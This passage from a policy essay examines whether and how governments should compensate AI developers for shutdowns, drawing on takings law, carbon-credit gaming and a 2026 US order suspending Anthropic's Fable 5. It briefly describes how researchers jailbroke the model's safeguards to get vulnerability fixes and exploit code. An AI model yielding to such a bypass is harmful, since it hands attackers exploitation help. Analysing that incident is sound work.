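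A law passed in advance could have avoided much of this by giving the government temporary power to order a nationwide cull, setting the bonus and explaining how valuers would calculate compensation. Ministers would still have had to decide within two days, but they would not have had to set the terms at a press conference.

The Danish government ordered the cull to stop a virus, but it also nearly ended fur farming in the country. The ban on mink farming was temporary and ended after 2022, but very few farmers went back. Their breeding animals were dead, and many had accepted compensation for closing permanently. Jensen had said at the press conference that the cull would in effect close the industry for years.

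## Whether expected compensation encourages investment in what may be banned

Danish mink farmers had built their farms long before anyone proposed a national cull, so the compensation they later received can hardly have influenced how many mink they kept. AI developers, by contrast, are still deciding how much to build, and they know that a government might one day order them to stop. If they expect the government to cover their losses, they may build more of what it might ban.

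Legal transition theory is the study of who should bear the losses when the law changes. It covers many kinds of government decision. In *Transition Policy* (2003), Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School gives the example of someone considering training as a doctor. Their income will depend on later decisions about taxes, health insurance, immigration and malpractice. Governments usually pay compensation when they take someone's land, but rarely when they change their spending priorities.

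### A project that may be banned

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a project that will earn 120 if it stays legal and nothing if the government bans it. The chance of a ban is 30%. Without compensation, the project earns an average of 84 (70% of 120), which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't build it. If the government promises to refund the cost after a ban, the average return rises by 30 to 114, and the company goes ahead.

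| Payment after a ban | Average return on 100 invested | Does the company build? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | No |
| Half the cost (50) | 99 | No |
| The full cost (100) | 114 | Yes |
| The full lost income (120) | 120 | Yes |

With a refund, the project still loses 16 on average, but the company now expects to gain 14 while taxpayers expect to lose 30, which is a case of moral hazard.

Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, analysed the same problem for landowners whose property the government might take. They found that paying nothing is efficient if the government's decision does not depend on how owners use their land. Full compensation is inefficient because an owner who expects it has no reason to worry that a new building might soon be demolished.

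If what owners build can influence the government's decision, neither rule is generally efficient. An owner who expects no compensation might build more, hoping the government will choose emptier land. Kaplow doubts that one owner could often change the route of a road this way. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, and each could make a shutdown more harmful to the public by getting more customers to depend on its systems.

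Miceli (2007) reached a different conclusion in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, finding that the compensation rule did not affect how much landowners invested. But in his model, the landowners themselves authorise how much land the government may acquire. The owners of AI companies are a small minority of the public that would decide on a ban, so this result may not apply to them.

### Insurance instead of public money

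Kaplow (1986) argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* that the risk that the law will change is much like any other business risk, and that markets can usually handle it better than governments. He later compared it to the risk of flooding. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains. If owners have to buy their own insurance, they pay higher premiums for larger buildings, so they take the danger into account.

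In the example above, an insurer would have to charge at least 30 for a policy that paid 100 after a ban. This premium would reduce the average return from 114 to 84, and the company would again decide not to build. Investors can also protect themselves by owning shares in many companies, so that a ban on one product costs each of them little. Kaplow therefore sees little need for the government to protect large companies with many shareholders from this kind of risk.

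Insurance would be harder to arrange for AI because a general ban would hit every developer, so an insurer could face all its claims at once. Kaplow also notes that makers of hazardous products may know more about hidden dangers than insurers do. If insurers can't tell which companies are riskiest, they have to charge everyone more, and the safer companies may stop buying cover. He suggests compulsory insurance as one possible solution.

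Besides refusing compensation, Kaplow would make producers pay for earlier damage if their product had been causing harm before anyone noticed. Otherwise, they would have no reason to worry about harm that regulators had yet to discover. He would not make them pay if the product became harmful only because circumstances had changed.

Much of this reasoning assumes that the government bans the right things. If it often bans useful products, the fear of an uncompensated ban will discourage companies from making them. Kaplow replies that even a mistaken ban leaves specialised equipment idle, so it is better if companies have built less of it. That is true of the equipment, but if companies build less, the public also loses the benefits a useful product would have provided before the ban.

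### Three arguments for paying

The legal scholar Frank Michelman argued in 1967 that when a government refuses compensation, the losers and their sympathisers resent it, and other people may work or invest less because they fear they will be next. He called these effects "demoralization costs" and compared them with the cost of settling claims, which is the time and effort of working out who should get what. By his test, if a ban has a net benefit of 100 and demoralisation would cost 40, the government should pay compensation if settling claims would cost 10, but not if it would cost 60. If both costs exceed 100, it should drop the ban.

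Michelman argued that losing property to a government decision discourages people more than losing it to an earthquake. People can adjust to random misfortune, but they will stay on edge and spend effort defending themselves if they think a majority might deliberately exploit them. By this reasoning, a few AI companies singled out for closure have a stronger claim to compensation than companies hurt by a general tax. Their claim is weaker if the government warned them of a possible ban before they invested.

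Kaplow accepts that investors will avoid a government that simply seizes wealth. But he rejects the common argument that owners deserve payment because they relied on the existing law. What owners can reasonably expect depends on whether governments usually compensate them, so their expectations can't be used to decide whether governments should do so.

A second argument for compensation is that governments will regulate too much if doing so costs them nothing. Blume and colleagues found that compensation may be necessary if officials ignore costs that don't appear in their budgets. Kaplow objects that officials don't personally collect the benefits of regulation either, so they might just as easily regulate too little. The evidence he cites is limited. Cordes and Weisbrod found in 1979 that federal highway money tended to go to states with lower compensation requirements, which suggests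 that having to pay discourages governments from acting. With AI, a government might delay an urgent shutdown because compensation would cost too much.

The third, political argument is that owners may block a good reform unless they are paid. Kaplow objects that compensation can also buy off opposition to bad reforms, particularly if only influential losers receive it. He adds that companies have more reason to lobby for a favourable law if they know they will be compensated for losing it.

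If a government decides to soften the loss, Kaplow generally prefers cash to letting existing owners carry on, because cash allows the harmful activity to stop. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues for sometimes exempting existing owners, since adapting to a new rule is expensive and compliance with the old one has already brought some of the benefit. An exemption could make sense for an old factory that already has some pollution controls, but much less so for an AI system too dangerous to leave running. Developers who expected an exemption would also hurry to finish new systems before the ban.

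### Factories that made more waste gas

The clearest evidence that companies respond to such payments comes from factories making the refrigerant HCFC-22. These factories also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that traps thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell the credits to polluters in richer countries.

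Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide. Destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that peak price, a factory could spend less than €12,000 to destroy a tonne of waste and sell the credits for about €280,000. A campaigner quoted in Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010) said destroying the waste was two to five times more profitable than selling the refrigerant.

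The scheme's designers had foreseen some of the danger. New factories could not join, and existing ones could earn credits only up to a limit based on their past refrigerant output. The rules also capped the waste that counted for each tonne of refrigerant at 3% or the factory's lowest recent rate, whichever was lower.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 19 projects and 163 of their monitoring reports. Most factories produced waste per tonne of refrigerant at, or just above, the highest rate that earned credits, although their rates had varied much more before the scheme. Two factories reached their annual limits early and could earn no credits for a whole monitoring period. Both had much lower waste rates during that period, and one factory's rate fell to 1.1%. Another factory made 15–20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached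 its limit. It shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, when its new crediting year began.

Comparing the same factory with and without the payment is a good way to isolate the payment's effect, but this comparison was possible at only two factories. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) also found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits.

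Two Russian chemical plants responded even more strongly to a related scheme. At one plant, waste SF6, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2% of useful output before the scheme to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Schneider estimated that the two plants received 28–33 million more credits than they should have.

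The effect on the climate is less certain. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) compared the credits given to 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 with estimates of what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. Some factories received too many credits, but others received none for some of the gas they destroyed because of the strict limits. The two errors nearly cancelled out. This result depends on estimates of emissions that nobody could observe, and it does not contradict the evidence that factories changed their behaviour to earn credits.

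In November 2011 the scheme's board cut the credits by two-thirds. In *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said this still left factories with a reason to make more refrigerant. Destruction cost less than €1 a tonne, so factories would profit even from a third of the credits whenever they sold for more than about €3 each.

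An AI developer would have less room to exploit compensation than these factories did. The factories could collect credits worth many times their costs, year after year, by adjusting a process they controlled. A developer that gets back only what it spent makes no profit from a ban, so it would not build a data centre in the hope of being made to close it. The refund would only make a risky investment safer, and there is little direct evidence of how much companies overinvest in that situation. The case of the Norwegian boat owners who dropped their own buyback plan when public money became available is only an anecdote.

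### How a promise could speed up AI building

A promised refund encourages more investment when investors think a ban is more likely. At a 2% chance of a ban, it adds an average of 2 to the return on every 100 invested, which few investors would notice. At a 30% chance, it adds 30. Politicians are also most likely to promise a refund when a ban looks likely.

When an investment is large, a promise of compensation can be worth a lot to investors even if they think a ban is unlikely. OpenAI's planned infrastructure will cost more than $1 trillion, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). If investors saw a 2% chance of losing all of it to a ban, a promise to refund the cost would be worth about $20 billion to them.

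A promise of compensation could also help developers borrow, much as a loan guarantee would. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" (quoted in Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). She said a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more on top of its investors' own money. If a guarantee raised the share of a data centre's cost that lenders would cover from 60% to 80%, the same investors' money would pay for twice as many data centres.

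Friar withdrew the suggestion that evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*.

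Senator Elizabeth Warren was not convinced, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee she raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) later noted that OpenAI had also asked the White House in March 2025 for tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and had asked in October for a semiconductor tax credit to cover more of the AI supply chain. These requests show that OpenAI wanted public support for building, though they don't contradict Altman's statement, which was about guarantees.

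A loan guarantee would have protected lenders if OpenAI's business failed, while compensation for a ban would pay only if the government shut it down. Lenders would value either promise because it makes repayment more likely. Altman's objection to rescuing companies from bad business decisions does not rule out asking for compensation after a government-ordered shutdown.

### Ways to limit the incentive

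A government can set a cut-off date and compensate owners only for what they built before it. Owners then bear the full risk of a ban on anything they build later. The date has to be no later than the announcement, or companies will rush to build in between. Germany's constitutional court used a similar rule when it refused to protect nuclear investments made after the government announced the 2011 shutdown.

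Cut-off dates have drawbacks. Carbon Market Watch warned that because new refrigerant factories could not earn credits, owners had a reason to keep old and inefficient ones running. For AI, the larger problem is how fast developers grow. If a developer doubles its computing capacity every year, a cut-off date set two years before a ban covers only a quarter of the capacity it owns when the ban begins. Most of its investment would go uncompensated, so the payment may not overcome its opposition.

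A promise to compensate owners at market value can raise the amount the government later has to pay. Suppose the government in the earlier example promises that, if it bans the project, it will pay what the project would have sold for just before the ban. Without the promise, buyers would pay only 84 for the finished project. If they trust the promise, they will pay up to 120, as if a ban were impossible.

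Paying only the unrecovered cost avoids this because the amount comes from the accounts and falls every year. It also excludes the huge profits that AI investors may be hoping for. To avoid overpaying for equipment that competition has already made worthless, the government could pay the lower of the unrecovered cost and the price the asset would have sold for if nobody expected compensation.

Partial payment weakens the incentive to build further. In the example, the company builds only if it expects to get back more than about 53 of the 100 it spends, so a promise of 50 would not persuade it to build. But once the project exists, an owner offered 50 would still lose money from a ban and might fight it. Larger payments are more likely to win the owner's consent, but also more likely to encourage companies to build in the first place.

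The government could instead announce that it will pay nobody, but investors may not believe it, which is the same time consistency problem as with ruling out fishing buybacks. The company in the example will build if it thinks the chance that the government will refund the cost anyway is more than 53%. Sacks's statement could not bind a later administration, and the more people depend on AI companies for jobs, savings and services, the harder it would be to let those companies fail.

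Another option follows from Kaplow's case for compulsory insurance. The government could guarantee compensation but charge developers for it in advance, with a premium that rises with the amount they build. In the example, a premium of 30 would cancel out the advantage of the refund, and developers would still know they would be paid after a ban. The premium would be hard to set, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI ban from past cases. If the government underestimates that chance, it will still subsidise the building of systems it may have to shut down.

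## The 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and what US law would owe an AI developer

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening and restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. This is the nearest example of an emergency AI withdrawal. A longer shutdown would raise the question of what the government would owe the developer under US law.

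### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 three days earlier. Both were versions of the same system, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted organisations, while Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

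At 1 p.m. the next day, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic left them running. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

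The order did not cover American users. Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. According to his account in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and he refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials thought Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, so a gap in its safeguards worried them more.

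Officials also had earlier doubts about Anthropic. A couple of weeks before, they had threatened export controls because a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The government also suspected that a China-linked group had used the model, according to a source in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

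Anthropic says it told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said the order gave no details of the threat. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could do the same.

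The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). But Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders can't judge the suspicions about China. The government also complained about Anthropic's conduct, and a cautious company could have paused the model while it investigated, though 90 minutes was very little time to decide.

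### How access came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, four days after letting some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

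Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to some future models, computing capacity, and staff to help with testing.

The government did not need to pay for Anthropic's consent, because it could keep the models offline by threatening prosecution. Anthropic made concessions to bring them back online, whereas an owner in a buyout accepts money to withdraw a technology.

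### What Anthropic and its customers lost

Anthropic has not published a figure for its losses. It lost 18 full days of sales of its newest models, though some customers probably used its older ones instead. Investors' uncertainty about whether it could go on selling its best products may have cost it more, because it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to list its shares.

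Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. Its developers in Canada had lost access, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion dropped the case after the controls were lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

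Neither Anthropic nor any customer appears to have claimed or received compensation from the government. Anthropic apologised to its customers but did not mention refunds in either of its announcements.

The amount of a claim would have been hard to calculate. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year after running costs. Eighteen days offline would cost about $490 million, but if 60% of that business moved to the company's other models, the loss would be about $200 million. If half of that loss came from American users, the government could argue that it owed at most $100 million, because its order had not required the company to cut those users off. Anthropic could reply that it had no real choice, because the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, and the company had no way to check users' nationality.

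### Whether the order was lawful

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this rule covers using a chatbot. Users send a question and receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could respond that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation.

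Legion withdrew before a judge could decide. If the order was unlawful, the usual remedy was to cancel it, as the Supreme Court did with Truman's seizure of the steel mills. That would have restored access but not made up for lost sales.

A developer can't count on a judge to reject a national security claim. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A California judge ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). A divided appeals court in Washington then found that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

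### Why model weights are trade secrets

A developer seeking compensation for a lawful shutdown would first have to show that the government had taken its property. Buildings and chips are clearly property, but they can be used to run other software, so most of the value a ban would destroy is in the weights.

Musser explains why copyright and patents give model weights little protection. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. A patent requires a specific invention, whereas AI developers mostly improve their models through better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information only as long as its owner keeps it secret.

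The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be private property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to assess competitors' products. The Court held that Monsanto was entitled to compensation only for data it had submitted while the law promised secrecy.

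In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients in their products. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication was a "total wipeout", because a secret loses all its value as a secret once it is public. The other thought the wipeout rule applied only to land, but found that the law failed the Penn Central test.

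In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on the same theory to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI's appeal was pending in June. The ruling leaves open what would happen if a government demanded a model's weights.

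### A ban compared with a seizure

Monsanto and the tobacco companies objected to governments using or revealing their secrets, which a shutdown order doesn't do. The developer still has the weights and can keep rivals from seeing them, but can't earn money from them. As in the wartime cases, a developer would have a much better claim if the government ran the model itself.

| What the government does | Closest precedent | Likely strength of the claim |
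|---|---|---|
| Takes the weights and runs the model | Kimball Laundry, Monsanto | Strong |
| Publishes the weights | Philip Morris v. Reilly | Fairly strong |
| Bans the model permanently | Wartime gold mines | Uncertain, probably weak |
| Destroys every copy in an emergency | Manila oil terminals | Weak |
| Bans the model for a few weeks | Lake Tahoe building freeze | Very weak |

These are rough judgements, because courts have seldom decided whether a government has taken a trade secret. In the Lake Tahoe case of 2002, the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

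Even if a permanent ban wiped out the weights' entire value, a court could refuse to apply the total wipeout rule and use the Penn Central test instead. When the Supreme Court set out the total wipeout rule for land in 1992, it added that owners of other commercial property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

The size of the loss would depend on what the court counted as the property. A ban on Fable 5 alone would destroy nearly all of that model's value but much less of the value of Anthropic's whole business. A ban on every frontier model would cause a much larger loss under either approach.

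The developer's expectations would also matter. Anthropic had warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair legal process. Both positions would make it harder for the company to claim that it could not have foreseen a ban. An executive order issued ten days before the shutdown would help the company, because it disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Future developers would have a weaker argument, because they have now seen the government pull a model from the market.

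The TikTok case suggests how a court might approach a ban on a digital business. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the US market. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's argument that this was an uncompensated taking. The court reasoned that even if China blocked the sale of the app's recommendation algorithm, the company could still sell its other code, user base and brand. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge.

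An AI developer could distinguish its case from TikTok's if the government banned its model under any owner, because nobody would pay much for weights they could not use. But the developer could still sell its chips, its brand and perhaps its less capable models, so a court might again find that the business had kept some value.

### Emergencies and public health

Even a developer that met these tests could lose because of the danger its system posed. The emergency exception that defeated the oil companies' claim for the Manila terminals might apply, and Musser notes that states have traditionally had more freedom to restrict property to protect public health. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owner of a brewery that lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. The Court reasoned that stopping a harmful use of property was different from taking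 the property for public use.

Later rulings narrowed this exception for land. If a new rule wipes out all of a property's value, the government can't avoid paying just by calling the use harmful. It has to show that existing law, such as nuisance law, already forbade that use. Courts have not settled how far this applies to AI models.

A government with strong evidence that a model was about to help cause mass deaths would have a good chance of not having to compensate the developer. That chance would be lower if its case rested on a disputed jailbreak that other models could reproduce. The legal duty to pay is therefore weakest in the gravest emergencies, when the government most needs the developer to cooperate quickly.

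### Writing payment into a shutdown law

After the Fable 5 order, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* called for public criteria for restricting models, written evidence of broad harm, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders unless they are renewed. These reforms would make unjustified shutdowns rarer and shorter, but they include no compensation.

If Congress passed a shutdown law that provided no payment, a developer could still bring a constitutional claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government. The wartime owners waited seven to sixteen years for the Supreme Court to decide their claims. Musser recommends that disclosure laws send disputes over value to arbitration first, as the law in *Monsanto* did. A shutdown law could do the same, with a formula agreed in advance.

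Such a law could also cover people whom the takings clause would probably leave out. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, but courts rarely compensate customers when a government restricts their supplier. Congress could pay those customers, as Denmark paid businesses that depended on mink farms, and could pay a developer more quickly and generously than a court would. Without such a law, a developer ordered to switch off a dangerous model should expect to be treated more like the gold mine owners, who got nothing, than like the family that owned the Kimball Laundry.

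## What a buyout of frontier AI would cost

If the US government ordered developers to switch off their models, the courts might award them nothing, but Congress could still choose to pay. Compensating Anthropic and OpenAI for six months of lost sales would cost at least $54 billion at recent rates, and buying both companies outright would cost about $3.5 trillion. Paying data-centre owners for AI equipment they had not yet written off might cost around $560 billion. These estimates differ because they measure different losses, and each depends on assumptions that the government and the owners would dispute.

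### Buying Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The larger figure includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees, and anyone buying the whole company would have to pay for those too.

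By 3 December the share price had reached a record $122.18, which valued the shares already issued at roughly $1.63 trillion, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported. The fully diluted value would then be about $2.2 trillion. Eight days earlier the price had briefly fallen to $73.85, and a buyout at that price would have cost almost $900 billion less.

OpenAI has no public share price because it has delayed its listing until 2027 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). In November it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The round came to $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so the valuation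 is based on the sale of about 1% of the company.

The two companies together would therefore cost about $3.5 trillion, or about $4.5 trillion if the owners demanded 30% above the market price, as sellers of whole companies often do. But the government would also acquire the companies' cash. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has since raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)). Subtracting both amounts brings the net cost, without the 30% premium, to about $3.2 trillion.

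Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Investors expect it to pay for these out of future sales, but if the government closed the company, the sales would stop and the contracts would remain. One equipment lease requires about $125 billion in rent over five years, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. Cancellation costs vary by contract. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice (InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*). Ending that contract would cost about $3.75 billion, while paying the rent until it expires would cost about $36 billion.

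Google, Meta and SpaceX also develop frontier models, but their AI businesses have no separate market price. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in late October when its shares fell 13% in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). This implies that the whole company, including search, advertising and cloud, had been worth about $3.8 trillion. A government that wanted to close only Google's AI development would have to estimate what that part was worth, so $3.5 trillion is not the price of buying out every frontier developer.

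### Counting the same value twice

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic that was worth more than $100 billion at $83 a share, and almost 50% more at the December record. If the government bought Anthropic, it would pay Amazon and Google for those stakes, and it would pay for them again if it then compensated Amazon and Alphabet shareholders for the fall in their share prices.

Many other companies have similar links. Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have each invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, warn that circular financing deals among the main companies may concentrate the market further. In such a deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. If OpenAI closed, Nvidia would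 lose both the value of its stake and future chip sales. Both losses would lower Nvidia's share price, so compensating for the fall in that price and also for the stake would count the stake twice.

Computing contracts can also lead a government to pay for the same loss twice. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and an AI developer agrees to rent it for $12 billion. The government bans the work and refunds the company's $10 billion. If it also gives the developer $12 billion to pay the rent, the company receives $22 billion for something that would have brought in $12 billion. The government should cover either the building or the rent.

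A buyout can pay for the developer's shares and also compensate the data centre's owner without counting the same loss twice. The share price already reflects the rent the developer expects to pay, so shareholders lose the profit left after rent, and the data centre's owner loses the rent.

### Refunding the cost of the equipment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing equipment that AI developers use. They spent about $410 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lasting assets in 2025, and in the spring of 2026 they planned to spend $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of October the plans came to $720–740 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft had cut its plans by $5 billion because of late deliveries. Its figures imply that the four companies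 spent about $250 billion in 2024.

A simple way to estimate the unrecovered cost is to assume that everything the company buys lasts five years, loses value evenly over that time and is in use for half of the year of purchase.

| Year of purchase | Spending, $ billion | Share not yet written off at the end of 2026 | Unrecovered cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| 2025 | 410 | 70% | 287 |
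| 2026 | 730 | 90% | 657 |
| Total | 1,390 | | 1,069 |

The last two years account for about $940 billion of the total. The changes to the 2026 plans hardly affect the total, but it would fall to about $855 billion if the equipment lasted only three years and rise to about $1.12 trillion if it lasted six. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so a proper valuation would treat them separately.

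Some of this money was not spent on AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all four companies need servers for ordinary storage, websites and office software. If a quarter of the spending was for other purposes, $800 billion of unrecovered AI cost remains. Owners could also use some of the AI equipment for scientific computing or sell it. If reuse and resale preserved 30% of that $800 billion, the loss would be about $560 billion.

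These two percentages are guesses. If only 10% of the spending was unrelated to AI and owners could recover only 10% of the equipment's value, the loss would be about $870 billion. If those shares were 40% and 50%, it would be about $320 billion. Owners might struggle to recover even 10% if millions of AI chips went on sale at once.

The estimate also leaves out other owners, such as SpaceX. The company planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, in rockets as well as data centres, and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

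The cost of a buyout is growing quickly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reported that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027. If the same four companies spent that much, their unrecovered cost would rise from about $1.07 trillion to $1.84 trillion by the end of 2027, before any adjustment for other uses. Each month of delay would add about $64 billion.

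### Paying for a six-month pause

A temporary pause would leave the companies with their models, staff and equipment, so the government could compensate them for lost business without buying anything. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. Both figures are unaudited, and OpenAI's comes from people familiar with its accounts. The companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

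At that quarter's rate, the two companies would lose about $54 billion in sales over six months. OpenAI's sales were growing, so its rate was higher by the end of the quarter. It told investors that it ended September with revenue of roughly $50 billion a year, though another report put this at $70 billion. With these figures for OpenAI, the combined loss rises to $59 billion or $69 billion. If both companies kept growing at their third-quarter rates of nearly 50%, the lost sales over the following two quarters would be about $99 billion.

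Lost revenue overstates what a pause would cost the companies, because they would also spend less. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had a quarterly operating loss of $10.9 billion and Anthropic had one of $567 million. Together they were spending about $38 billion a quarter to earn $27 billion. If they could avoid a third of their costs, a six-month pause would cost them about $28 billion instead of $54 billion. If they could avoid 70%, it would cost them almost nothing in the short term.

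Frontier AI companies that temporarily stopped selling their models probably wouldn't save much, since they would still owe salaries and rent on computers. They might also lose customers permanently, especially if rivals abroad kept selling. A government could cover the continuing bills during the halt, then pay something for lost customers once it could see how many had come back.

### One model, all development or all computing

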